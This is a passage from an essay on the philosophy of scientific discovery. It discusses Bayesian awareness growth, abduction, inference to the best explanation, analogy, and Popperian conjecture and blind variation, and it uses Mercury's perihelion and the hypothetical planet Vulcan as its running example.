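A defender of fixed ratios can split these episodes into two steps. The man first adds the party to his list and keeps the old ratios, then learns something separately that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between the steps to explain the second. In their view, a new possibility can change how someone understands the old ones, so there is no general way to separate the probabilities it affects from those it doesn't. They still accept fixed ratios when the new possibility doesn't affect how two old ones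 compare. Aronowitz objects that their account allows so much freedom that it is hard to test.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, goes further and argues that no formal restriction will rescue the rule. In the first case, a guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord hears singing in the shower and thinks the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. The guest then realises that there could be another tenant. In the second case, someone about to toss a fair coin believes that the tails side always shows a lion, then realises that some coins show Stonehenge instead. In the table, the new possibility has a probability of 0.2 in both cases.

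| Case | Hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Shower | Bob | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Shower | Another tenant | – | 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin | Tails with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Coin | Tails with Stonehenge | – | 0.2 |

Learning that there is another tenant should lower the probabilities of the landlord and Bob equally, which makes it more probable than before that the singer is a tenant. Learning that there is a second design for tails should lower only the probability of the lion, because it gives no reason to expect tails more often. The two cases need different answers even though they have the same starting probabilities and logical structure. Keeping every ratio would be even worse, because it would leave no probability for the other tenant. "Landlord" was as probable as "Bob" and also as probable as "a tenant", so keeping both ratios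 would make "Bob" and "a tenant" equally probable.

Mahtani explains this by saying that people already have attitudes to possibilities that haven't occurred to them. A first-time visitor to what looks like a shared house would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who had stayed there many times would be astonished. These attitudes help determine how the probabilities should change. The explanation is convincing for tenants and coins, but Mahtani doesn't claim that it covers radically new concepts, and it is hard to see what attitude an astronomer in 1859 could have had to the curvature of space and time.

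When the old ratios can't be trusted, a Bayesian can fall back on a proposal by Strevens, described by Romanovskiy, to keep a record of all the evidence, assign fresh priors to the whole list of hypotheses whenever it grows, and apply Bayes' rule to the entire record again. This is always possible, and it lets ratios change. But nothing ties the fresh priors to the old ones, so two people who agreed before the new theory appeared may disagree sharply afterwards without either having made a mistake.

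### A defence of the catch-all

Many of these proposals try to avoid giving the catch-all a definite probability. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, thinks this is unnecessary, because people can assign a probability to a hypothesis without knowing its content. In de Canson's example, someone receives a wrapped book and expects a novel or a collection of poems. If the giver loves experimental literature, the recipient has good reason to think that it is neither. Similarly, physicists who know how many successful theories their predecessors gave up have some reason to expect that today's will be given up too. The argument from unconceived alternatives, serious rivals that nobody has yet thought of, is of this kind. Ordinary hypotheses can also be as obscure as the catch-all. Someone with no training in physics who hears that the candidates are supersymmetry, quantum gravity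 and "something else" understands none of the three.

De Canson also argues that a standard Bayesian needs a catch-all. Anyone who assigns a probability to a proposition must also assign one to its negation. If the total probability covers everything that could be the case, a person who considers "novel" and "poems" already has a probability for "neither". Coming to think of short stories splits "neither" into "short stories" and "something else still". All awareness growth is then refinement, which means learning to tell apart possibilities one had lumped together.

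This is a good answer to the claim that the catch-all can never have a reasonable prior. Romanovskiy agrees that the history of science may justify a high prior for fundamental theories, but doubts that similar grounds exist for more modest questions, such as whether syphilis came to Europe from the Americas. De Canson's examples do less to fill the gap in the Mercury table, because they are evidence about the probability that the truth is off the list, but not about the probability of a 43-arcsecond shift if it is. Treating all awareness growth as refinement also doesn't settle what happens to the old ratios, since the filmgoer's ratio changed through refinement.

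### Do open-minded Bayesians reach the truth?

Bayesians often defend their method by its long-run results. If the true hypothesis is on the reasoner's list of hypotheses with a prior above zero, the reasoner's predictions will converge to the true probabilities with probability one. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked whether this still holds when the list can grow. It does if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, because from then on the reasoner is an ordinary Bayesian. If false hypotheses keep arriving forever, the guarantee fails, even when the true one is already on the list.

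The trouble comes from hypotheses tailored to the data. Suppose a coin is fair and the reasoner already has this hypothesis. After 20 tosses, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly the sequence it did, and adds a biased prediction for the next toss. The probability of that sequence is about one in a million if the coin is fair, and one under the new hypothesis. So even if the new hypothesis has a prior a thousand times smaller, it ends up about a thousand times more probable than the fair-coin hypothesis. Further tosses will count against it, but after enough of them someone can propose another hypothesis of the same kind. Each new hypothesis may get a smaller share of the catch-all's probability than the last, but fitting a longer record of tosses makes up for this. If this continues, the reasoner's predictions never settle at one half. Earman feared that new theories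 would start with too little probability, but Sterkenburg and de Heide's example shows that they can also end up with too much.

Their solution is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting the old evidence. The reasoner treats it as if it had predicted that evidence exactly as well as the reasoner did, so its posterior when it is added equals its prior. Together with a limited reserve of probability for new hypotheses, this restores convergence, at least for predictions of the next observation. But in the Mercury example, general relativity would then start at about 0.04 instead of 0.23, because its agreement with the 43 arcseconds would be ignored. That gives up the main thing Wenmackers and Romeijn wanted to explain. The solution may also be more cautious than science needs. Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge that scientists don't normally keep adding hypotheses when the ones they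 have fit the data well, and that a rule about when to add them might help, but they leave this for further work.

This solution treats Einstein's theory like the tailored hypothesis about the coin, although people arrived at the two in very different ways. Hall could choose the exponent in his law of gravity to match Mercury's orbit, so the match only weakly supports his law, whereas Einstein's theory had no comparable number to adjust.

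Aronowitz argues that how we respond to a new theory should depend partly on where it came from. Some theories come from learning, as when Kepler built a physical theory in stages by analogy, while others come from a whim, chance or another person. A Bayesian could treat the origin as more evidence by asking how probable it is that this person, working in this way, would have proposed this theory if it were false. Answering that requires a view of how people find theories and why they pass them on, which none of the rules for updating supplies. A theory's close fit with known data is weaker evidence if the person proposing it tried a thousand formulas and reported the best one, or is an adviser who selects ideas to win the listener's approval.

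## Can one reason from a puzzling fact to a new hypothesis?

A Bayesian can assign a probability to a new theory only after somebody has thought of it. Peirce believed that thinking of it was itself a kind of reasoning, which he called abduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* quotes his claim that this is "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea". In *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*, part of a lecture he gave at Harvard in 1903, Peirce set out its form:

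1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

In the case of Neptune, C is the odd path of Uranus and A is an unseen planet. Peirce claimed only that C gives a reason to suspect A, because the same fact can support suspicions that contradict each other. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) gives the example of a flame that goes out in a vacuum. We would expect this if burning combines a substance with oxygen, but also if burning releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, since a vacuum has no air to absorb it.

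Hanson's version, from around 1960, starts earlier in the process. Its second step is that the surprising facts would follow from a hypothesis of a certain type, and its conclusion is that there is good reason to work one out. An astronomer in 1859 without an equation could have reasoned that Mercury's extra movement would be unsurprising if gravity near the Sun differed slightly from Newton's law, so it was worth trying to work out such a law. This seems closer to how research begins. But the type includes both Hall's altered exponent and general relativity, and the reasoning doesn't show how to get from the type to the right hypothesis.

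### The hypothesis is already in the premises

In 1958 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that Peirce's inference can't lead to a new idea. The hypothesis A appears in the second step, so the reasoner must have thought of it before reaching the conclusion. The schema is a way to assess A, and something else has to produce it. Hanson's version has the same problem, because the reasoner must already have the type of hypothesis in mind.

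Peirce had noticed this himself. He wrote that nobody can conjecture A "until its entire content is already present in the premiss", and he tried to explain how the content gets there. He argued that a fantastic hypothesis doesn't require a fantastic experience, because reasoning can rearrange things a person has perceived separately. This brings him close to Ullman and colleagues, whose learner builds theories from parts. But he thought the parts ultimately come from "the uncontrolled part of the mind", since a series of deliberate acts has to start somewhere. In his view, deliberate control "originates nothing" and can only hold ideas back.

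Frankfurt considered another reading, on which abduction means adopting a hypothesis for further investigation, not inventing it. He rejected this too, arguing that infinitely many hypotheses may account for a given fact, so the schema would hardly narrow the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that making a fact a matter of course may require a satisfactory explanation of it, and that few of those hypotheses provide one.

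Scholars still disagree about what Peirce meant by abduction, partly because he changed his mind over several decades. Cabrera writes in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that some take it to be a way of generating hypotheses, while others place it in the stage of pursuit. The schema can be used for pursuit, and this reading agrees with Nyrup's view of what explanatory power is good for.

Philosophers now separate two tasks that Peirce called abduction. In selective abduction, the reasoner picks from existing hypotheses, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to known diseases. In creative abduction, the reasoner comes up with a new one. Lorenzo Magnani calls the difficulties of these tasks the cut-down problem and the fill-up problem, respectively. In *Abductive Computational Systems*, Sood, Grace and colleagues (2025) reviewed theories of abduction from philosophy, science and design,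 and found no straightforward model of how to generate creative hypotheses.

### Inference to the best explanation

Most philosophers who write about abduction today mean a method of choosing among hypotheses. In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman named it inference to the best explanation. Under his rule, one may infer that a hypothesis is true if it would explain the evidence better than any rival. For Harman, a hypothesis might be better because, for example, it is simpler, more plausible or less ad hoc, or because it explains more. Unlike Peirce's rule, Harman's compares rival hypotheses. It also lets one conclude that a hypothesis is true, whereas Peirce's lets one conclude only that there is reason to suspect it is true.

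Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, adds that the explanations must compete and that the winner must be good enough, since scientists sometimes decline to accept any of the candidates. He also distinguishes the likeliest explanation from the loveliest, the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power" is very likely but explains almost nothing. Telling scientists to infer the likeliest explanation wouldn't help them, because they want to know which one that is. Lipton proposes that they use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. The guide is imperfect, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) cites experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people grossly overrated the probability of simple explanations.

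Lipton's main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor who investigated childbed fever in the 1840s. Semmelweis considered epidemic influences, overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment as possible causes. Almost all the cases were in one of the hospital's two maternity wards, so he asked why women fell ill in that ward and not in the other. The contrast ruled out every cause the wards had in common. One difference was that medical students came straight from autopsies to examine women in the ward with most of the cases, but did not examine women in the other. Semmelweis concluded that the students were infecting the women. This hypothesis also explained why the fever declined when he made the students disinfect their hands.

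Comparing the wards ruled out bad hypotheses and showed where to look for a better one, but it did not give Semmelweis the idea of infection from corpses. He got that idea in 1847, when his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. Kolletschka's illness resembled childbed fever, and Semmelweis inferred that the two had the same cause.

### Analogy as the creative step

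Semmelweis reasoned from one case to a similar one, and many attempts to explain creative abduction start from steps like this. In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse analysed how scientists use analogies to extend their theories. Gas molecules move and collide as billiard balls do, but they have no colour. Billiard balls also have properties that nobody has yet looked for in molecules, and each one suggests the hypothesis that molecules share it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls her analysis a substantial advance, and notes that later accounts represent the relations within each field in more detail.

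The best-known later account is the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, which she and her colleagues applied to Kepler in 1997. Kepler wanted to know why planets further from the Sun move more slowly, and he supposed that a power from the Sun pushes them around. It seemed odd that such a power could cross empty space without leaving a trace, so he compared it to light, which we see only when it reaches an object. Light also weakens with distance, as his power would have to if it pushed the outer planets less. Kepler worked on the comparison for years and noted where it broke down. His writings are unusually frank about false starts, which makes them better evidence than most. Still, an author may use an analogy in a published book to persuade readers, having first reached the idea some other way.

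*Deep Analogical Inference as the Origin of Hypotheses* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2018) turns Gentner's theory into a formal account of where candidate hypotheses come from. In this account, knowledge consists of objects and the relations between them, and an analogy has two stages.

1. **Matching.** The reasoner lines up two pieces of knowledge. In the solar system, the Sun attracts a planet. In an atom, the nucleus attracts an electron. The relation "attracts" appears in both, so the Sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planet to the electron. Each item can have only one partner, and when two relations correspond, so must the things they relate.
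2. **Projection.** The reasoner copies over something attached to the matched part. The planet revolves around the Sun because of the attraction, so perhaps the electron revolves around the nucleus for the same reason.

Blokpoel and colleagues let this process repeat. Each projection adds to the description of the puzzling fact, and the richer description may match something that the original didn't. Their example is a man in a noisy pub who sees a friend put her fingertips together in a triangle. The triangle might suggest a roof, which suggests a house, which suggests that she is going home. If he knows that she likes role-playing games, the triangle might instead suggest a wizard's hat and an invitation to play. The theory's output is the set of all hypotheses that such chains can reach, and choosing among them is a separate task.

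They list seven requirements for any theory of this kind and argue that theirs meets six.

| Requirement | Meaning | How the theory meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropy | Anything the person knows could be relevant | Any piece of knowledge can enter a chain |
| Open-endedness | The set contains every hypothesis the person could in principle generate | It includes the results of all possible chains |
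| Novelty | The set can contain hypotheses the person has never had | Analogies carry relations from one field to another |
| Groundedness | Each hypothesis has a definite link to the observation | Every chain of matches leads back to it |
| Sensibility | Each hypothesis could, in some context, explain the observation | An analogy requires shared structure |
| Psychological realism | Human minds could work this way | Experiments support Gentner's theory of matching and projection |
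| Computational tractability | A mind with limited resources could do it | Unsolved |

The unsolved requirement conflicts with isotropy and open-endedness. If a person had only 100 pieces of knowledge and any of them could follow any other, there would be about nine billion chains of five different pieces. Yet the man in the pub understands the gesture almost at once. Blokpoel and colleagues reply that a large space isn't necessarily hard to search, because its structure may allow shortcuts. They propose looking for restrictions that would make the search feasible, but haven't identified any that do. Until someone does, the theory describes the set of hypotheses a person could reach but doesn't explain how anyone reaches a good one.

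The theory also takes the person's knowledge as given. Blokpoel and colleagues reasonably treat how people acquire that knowledge as a separate question, but much of the difficulty may lie in acquiring it. In their version of matching, two relations can correspond only if they have the same label, so "attracts" matches "attracts" but not "pulls". An analogy may therefore depend on somebody having already described both cases in the same terms.

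Mercury's orbit shows the limits of analogy. Le Verrier had explained irregularities in Uranus's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, and he only had to apply the same idea to Mercury. Nobody could have reached general relativity, the eventual explanation, by a similar step in 1859. The theory depended on special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, and on a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann had described in a lecture in 1854 but that didn't appear in print until 1868.

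### The best of a bad lot

In 1989 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen made a related argument against relying on inference to the best explanation. It can select only from hypotheses that people have proposed, so "our selection may well be the best of a bad lot". Scientists can conclude that the best explanation is true only if they assume that the true hypothesis is probably among those proposed, and van Fraassen saw no reason to assume this.

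Much depends on the assumption that the true explanation is among the candidates. Suppose it is among astronomers' candidates 40% of the time, and that they pick it 95% of the time when it is. They then find it in 0.95 × 0.40 = 38% of cases, and choosing better could raise that to at most 40%. Adding the catch-all to the candidates doesn't help much because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, something so vague will do badly as an explanation even when it is correct.

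This shows only that the inference could fail, as any inference that goes beyond its evidence can. The philosopher Kyle Stanford strengthened the argument in 2006 by showing that such failures have happened repeatedly. His central case is nineteenth-century heredity research. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each defended a different theory of how offspring inherit characteristics, and all three theories were false. Dellsén judges that none of them explains heredity as well as the chromosome theory, which nobody formulated until the early twentieth century. Stanford called such unformulated theories unconceived alternatives. If able scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious rivals to their theories, we should expect today's scientists to be doing the same.

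The argument is strongest for theories about things nobody can observe directly, where there are few limits on what the truth might be. It gives little reason to doubt that one of two housemates left a mess in the kitchen. It also depends on today's scientists being no better than their predecessors at finding alternatives, which is hard to check.

Vulcan fits van Fraassen's description closely. In 1860 it was arguably the best explanation of Mercury's orbit that anyone had proposed, and its rivals were false too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence of abduction that treats each success, such as Neptune, as further evidence that the method is reliable. By the same reasoning, failures such as Vulcan must count as evidence against its reliability.

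### What the replies save

Lipton replied in 1993 that it is inconsistent to trust scientists to rank explanations but doubt that they can think of true ones. Ranking relies on background theories. If scientists rank reliably, most of those theories must be true, and somebody must have thought of them. If this reply works, we can keep Harman's original rule and infer that the best explanation we have is true.

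Dellsén answers that people can reason well from false beliefs. A logician may draw valid conclusions from false premises, and a scientist may rank theories correctly given the background theories of the day. Geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift partly because the geophysics they accepted seemed to make it impossible, and they reversed the ranking when the geophysics changed. Mercury is an even harder case for Lipton, because the background theory was nearly right. Newton's law accounted for about 93% of the real movement of Mercury's perihelion, and astronomers had used it to find Neptune, but the right explanation of the remaining movement was still not among their candidates.

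The philosopher Stathis Psillos also relies on background knowledge, which in his view leaves scientists only a few serious explanations to compare. This too would justify the inference to truth, but only where the background knowledge is sound. Cabrera, who is sympathetic to the reply, gives an example where background knowledge misled physicists. For almost twenty years they resisted Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in particles, because they had such good evidence that it was a wave. Cabrera responds that every kind of inductive reasoning can go wrong in this way, and that doubting all background knowledge would mean giving up induction. But one can doubt a particular piece of background knowledge without doubting all of it. In Mercury's case, background knowledge gave astronomers a reason to keep the law of gravity, which turned out to need changing.

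Lipton requires the best explanation to be good enough, a more cautious rule that lets scientists decline to infer any of their candidates when all are poor. The rule does little to address Stanford's cases because, as Dellsén observes, scientists would hardly have accepted the failed theories of the past unless they had considered them good enough. Le Verrier, for example, clearly considered Vulcan a good enough explanation.

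Davey argues in *There Are No Bad Lots* that if someone is justified in believing that a hypothesis H is the best of all the easily available explanations, they are justified in believing H. Easily available explanations include those the person would find by thinking calmly or asking an expert. A man who finds a mess in the kitchen and angrily blames one housemate without considering the other isn't justified, because he has missed an easily available explanation.

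General relativity wasn't easily available to anyone in 1859, so Davey needs a further argument for cases like Vulcan. He imagines people searching an unfamiliar forest for Bigfoot. They find nothing, and the best explanation seems to be that there is no Bigfoot there. But the forest keeps surprising them, so they can't be confident that future searches will support this conclusion. For the same reason, Davey argues, they can't be confident that it will remain the best available explanation. He thinks people are justified in calling an explanation the best only if they have grounds for expecting it to stay the best. Without such grounds, the searchers have only a conjecture, and the rule doesn't apply.

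One could object that "best of those available" describes the present list, which people can assess without predicting anything. Davey replies that anyone who lowers the standard for this judgement must also lower it for believing H. His rule may well be right, but its premise is hard to establish. An astronomer in 1860 would have had to know whether the planet would remain the best explanation, which depended on alternatives nobody had yet thought of. Davey acknowledges that someone who doubts scientific theories can accept his rule but deny its premise.

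Dellsén describes several weaker inferences. One concludes only that a hypothesis is more probable than its available rivals, which is often enough to adopt it as a working hypothesis. This inference would have justified searching for Vulcan, but not announcing that it existed. It isn't enough when people need to rely on a theory. For example, governments that act on the theory that human activity is warming the planet need it to be very probably true, not just more probable than its available rivals.

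Another option is to infer only what the leading explanations have in common. The main theories of how life began differ on which nucleic acid came first, but they all imply that some nucleic acid did. This works less well for Mercury's orbit. Two of the proposed explanations, a single planet and a swarm of small bodies, both imply unseen matter near the Sun, which was false. If we also consider a change to the law of gravity, the explanations share only the conclusion that known bodies obeying Newton's law don't fully explain the orbit, which astronomers already knew.

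Dellsén's fullest answer is a process he calls explanatory consolidation. Scientists may eventually infer that a hypothesis is true if evidence for it accumulates and repeated attempts to find a better explanation fail. Because this requires a long investigation, it would not have justified Le Verrier's early announcement of Vulcan.

A failed search for a better explanation is stronger evidence that none exists if the searchers had a good chance of finding one. Suppose the probability that a better explanation exists is 50%, and 20 scientists look for it independently without success. If each had a 10% chance of finding it if it existed, the probability that it exists drops to about 11%. If each had a 0.1% chance, the probability stays above 49%. An astronomer in 1900, after forty years of failed attempts to explain Mercury's orbit, had no good way of knowing which chance of success was closer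 to the truth.

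## Could hypotheses be guesses that criticism then sorts?

An astronomer in 1900 could not tell whether anyone had proposed the right explanation of Mercury's orbit. Popper regarded this as the normal state of science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, first published in German in 1934), he wrote that there is "no such thing as a logical method of having new ideas". In his view, a theory needs no support when someone proposes it, but people must then deduce predictions from it, compare them with observations, and reject the theory if the predictions fail. This needs only deductive logic. One true statement about Mercury's perihelion can contradict Kepler's law that all planets move in ellipses, although no number of planets moving in ellipses can prove it.

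Popper (1962) argued in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* that people get from observations to a good theory by jumping to any theory, testing it, throwing it out if it is bad, and inventing another. He admitted that not everybody can do this, but thought there was no other way.

Popper also argued that guesses have to come before observations. When he told physics students in Vienna to observe carefully and write down what they had observed, they asked what he wanted them to observe. People need a problem or an expectation before they can decide what to look at or notice that something has happened again. Popper cites a report of puppies that sniffed a lit cigarette once and, days later, ran from a rolled piece of white paper. They couldn't have learned from repetition that the two were alike, because seeing the paper was a repetition only if they already treated it like the cigarette.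 Popper traced such expectations back to inborn ones, which can be wrong. A newborn baby "expects" to be fed, for example, but its parents may abandon it.

Popper made the same point about a machine that learns laws from repeated sequences of coloured counters. He had no doubt that someone could build one, but its designers would have to decide in advance which things count as similar and what kinds of law it can find. Like Bayesians, he accepted that every learner starts with some assumptions. He denied only that these assumptions make the learner's guesses probable.

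### Why Popper preferred improbable theories

In 1919 Popper described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. Popper came to think Adler could have explained anything this way. By that theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who risks his life to save the child may both feel inferior. The first may need to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt the rescue.

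Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that stars close to the Sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place, which astronomers could check during an eclipse. If they had found no shift, the theory would have been wrong. Popper concluded that a theory is better the more it rules out, and that evidence supports it only if the theory could have failed the test.

A theory that rules out more is also less probable before testing. "All planets move in ellipses" can't be more probable than "Mars moves in an ellipse", because the first implies the second. Popper therefore thought that scientists who want informative theories should not aim for probable ones. He proposed a separate measure, the degree of corroboration of a theory t by evidence e:

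C(t, e) = [P(e | t) − P(e)] ÷ [P(e | t) − P(t and e) + P(e)]

Suppose a theory has a prior probability of 0.01 and implies a prediction e. The table compares the case where people would otherwise think e unlikely with the case where they would expect it anyway.

| Result | P(e) | Posterior of the theory | Corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A risky prediction comes true | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| A safe prediction comes true | 0.90 | 0.011 | 0.05 |
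| Either prediction fails | – | 0 | −1 |

A Bayesian would also be more impressed by the risky prediction, whose success makes the theory twenty times as probable. But the theory is still probably false, so a Bayesian would hesitate to accept it, while Popper would call it well corroborated. Popper doubted that any formula could fully capture corroboration, because he counted a success only if it came from a serious attempt to refute the theory.

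Popper's preference for bold theories makes good sense as advice about which theories to test, since testing a bold theory can teach scientists a lot whatever the result. It is harder to defend as advice about which theories to rely on. Popper said that relying on the best-tested theory is reasonable because we have no more rational option. The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that corroboration, as Popper understood it, is only a record of past tests, so it gives an engineer no reason to expect that a well-corroborated theory will be right about the next bridge.

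### What "blind" means

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell extended this picture to all learning. He argued that a process of blind variation and selective retention is "fundamental to all inductive achievements", as Cziko quotes him in *Universal Selection Theory*. Variation produces new ideas, selection removes those that don't work, and retention keeps the rest as material for further variation. The model is natural selection, where mutations play the role that ideas play here.

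The word "blind" has caused much of the trouble. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, separates three meanings:

- **Random:** every possible guess is equally likely.
- **Undirected:** a guess is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. Biologists say this of mutations. Some mutations are much more common than others, but not because the organism needs them.
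- **Unjustified:** nobody knows in advance whether the guess is right.

In 1974 Campbell said that he meant "unjustified" by "blind". By this definition, a chemist who uses everything she knows about a compound to guess its structure is still guessing blindly, because her guess may be wrong.

Kronfeldner objects that this gives up the comparison with biology. Her example is August Kekulé's hypothesis that the benzene molecule is a ring. His knowledge of chemistry made some structures more likely to occur to him, and he used the same knowledge to judge them. Useful ideas were therefore more likely to occur to him because they were useful, which is what biologists deny about mutations. If "blind" means only that hypotheses can turn out wrong, hardly anyone would disagree. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton tries to make the term more precise. He describes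 each idea by its initial probability of occurring, its eventual usefulness, and what the thinker already knew about that usefulness. He also speaks of degrees of blindness, but Kronfeldner replies that only guidance comes in degrees, because "undirected" means having no guidance at all.

Stein and Lipton (1989), in *Where Guesses Come From*, defend a stronger version of Campbell's view. They admit that astronomers' conjectures tend to be about astronomy, which would be a miracle if the conjectures were random. Part of their explanation is that people don't see most of the failures. They illustrate this with a confidence trick described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A swindler tells half of a list of gamblers that team A will win and the other half that it will lose, then repeats this with only those who got the correct prediction. If the list has 1,024 names, one gambler will receive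 ten correct predictions in a row and may think the swindler can see the future. Similarly, a scientist may have rejected many ideas unconsciously, forgotten them, or invented a respectable derivation for a lucky guess.

Stein and Lipton don't think guesses sorted by criticism could account for something as complicated as Kepler's laws. They add that scientists narrow the search with heuristics, or rules of thumb, most of which survived earlier blind trials. They compare heuristics to the half-wing of a bird's ancestor, which was useless for flying but may have helped trap insects. Principia Cybernetica's *The Principle of Blind Variation* goes further and postulates that all knowledge that guides a search came from earlier trial and error.

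This may be true of the history of heuristics, but a guess that uses them is still directed. Kepler was convinced that some numerical relation connects the planets' distances and speeds, and that conviction guided his guesses, wherever it came from. Popper's account can allow for directed guesses, because it requires only that a guess be open to criticism.

### Criticism without an experiment

The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, thinks that being testable isn't enough to make a theory worth testing. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) he considers the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test this, but nobody should bother, because the theory doesn't explain how grass would cure a cold.

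He adds in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter while her daughter Persephone was in the underworld. One could replace Demeter with another god, or her sadness with anger, and the myth would explain winter just as well. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for part of the year. Changing these details would ruin the explanation, which also implies that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons.

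A Bayesian can capture part of this idea with likelihoods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adjusting the exponent in the law of gravity could have produced an extra movement of Mercury's perihelion of any whole number of arcseconds per century from 0 to 199, all equally probable. The adjustable law then gives the observed 43 a probability of 1 in 200. A theory that allows only 43 gives it a probability close to one, so the observation favours that theory by a factor of about 200. Deutsch rejects the idea that explanations have probabilities. But he offers no measure of how hard an explanation is to vary, and a critic's judgment of this depends on which changes the critic thinks of and what the critic already knows. For example, a critic who doesn't know that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere will miss one of the problems with the myth.

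Deutsch also denies that creativity consists of extrapolating from data. In his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012), he recalls seeing thousands of calendars on which the year began with "19". When the year 2000 came, he wasn't surprised to see "20", because he understood how calendars work. This is a good argument against the view that we simply expect what we have seen before, but a weaker one against Ullman and colleagues' learner, which also builds theories from parts and could rank a rule for counting years above the rule that years always begin with "19".

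### Is guessing too slow?

Even if we can recognise a good hypothesis by criticising it, guessing might take far too long to reach one. Suppose exactly one of 2^20 (1,048,576) hypotheses is true. Someone who tries them one at a time, and learns each time only whether that hypothesis is true, needs about 524,000 tries on average. But if each test rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, twenty tests are enough.

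The difference comes from how much the guesser learns from a mistake. In Cziko's example, a thief with a stolen bank card has to find the right PIN among 10,000. The machine only accepts or refuses each number, so a wrong guess gives the thief no clue about what to try next. If it also showed which digits were correct, the thief could try 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888, and would know the PIN by the tenth try at the latest.

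Scientific criticism can be of this more informative kind. When Semmelweis compared the two maternity wards, he ruled out every cause they had in common, including causes nobody had thought of. Tests also don't have to eliminate half the remaining hypotheses each time. If each one eliminates only a tenth, about 130 tests are enough to narrow a million hypotheses down to one. The objection is therefore strong only when people have to accept or reject guesses one by one, without learning about many others when one fails.

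This kind of criticism requires somebody who knows enough about the hypotheses to design tests that divide them. The tests must also be reliable, because one wrong result can eliminate the true hypothesis. If each of the twenty tests has a 95% chance of giving the right answer, the chance that all of them do is only about 36%. Even reliable tests can find the true hypothesis only if it is among the candidates.

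A critic can also score each guess and vary the best one so far, a method called hill-climbing. Cziko describes how a farmer can find the best amount of fertiliser by adding more until the yield drops. But suppose a low dose of a drug lowers blood pressure a little, a high dose lowers it a lot, and doses in between barely lower it. Small changes from the low dose will all look like mistakes, so the doctor has to make a larger jump to find the better dose.

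### Simon's case for rational search

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon thought Popper had given up on discovery too early. Downes's *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery* describes him as an early advocate of the view that discovery can be rational. In a 1973 essay, *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?*, Simon separated two tasks that philosophers had treated as one. The first is finding a pattern in the data already collected, and the second is showing that the pattern will continue in new data, which is the old problem of induction. A method can be good at the first task without solving the second.

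There can be norms for finding hypotheses as well as for testing them. Suppose the sequence 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 follows a rule that multiplies each number by a and adds b to get the next, where a and b are whole numbers from −10 to 10. There are 441 such rules, so trying them in random order takes 221 attempts on average. A better method is to look at the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are 2, 4, 8 and 16. They double each time, so a must be 2, and b is then −1. We can see that the second method is a better way to find the pattern without knowing whether the next number is 65.

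Popper could reply that looking at differences helps only because someone has already guessed what kind of rule to expect, and Campbell replied similarly. *Logic Theorist*, a program Simon helped write in the 1950s, looked for proofs in logic and kept any step that made a formula more similar to the one it was trying to prove. According to passages quoted in *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020), Campbell called this rule a partial truth that somebody had already discovered. The rule saved a lot of searching, but it also made the program miss roundabout proofs that begin by making the formula less similar. Campbell thought the search within the reduced space was still blind.

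Simon and Campbell thus agree about much of what happens in a search but disagree about which part to call discovery. Simon's emphasis is more useful to someone who wants to search better, because heuristics are the part people can improve, but Campbell's emphasis is a warning that a heuristic can rule out the answer.

### Which assumption should take the blame?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a failed prediction rarely counts against the tested theory alone. To derive a prediction, scientists also need auxiliary hypotheses, which are background assumptions about instruments and circumstances. When the prediction fails, the theory or at least one auxiliary hypothesis is false, but "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed", as Gershman (2018) quotes Duhem in *How to never be wrong*.

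Astronomers predicted the path of Uranus from Newton's law of gravity and the assumption that they knew every body with a noticeable pull on the planet. When Uranus strayed from that path, Le Verrier correctly blamed the assumption, but he was wrong to blame it for the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit too.

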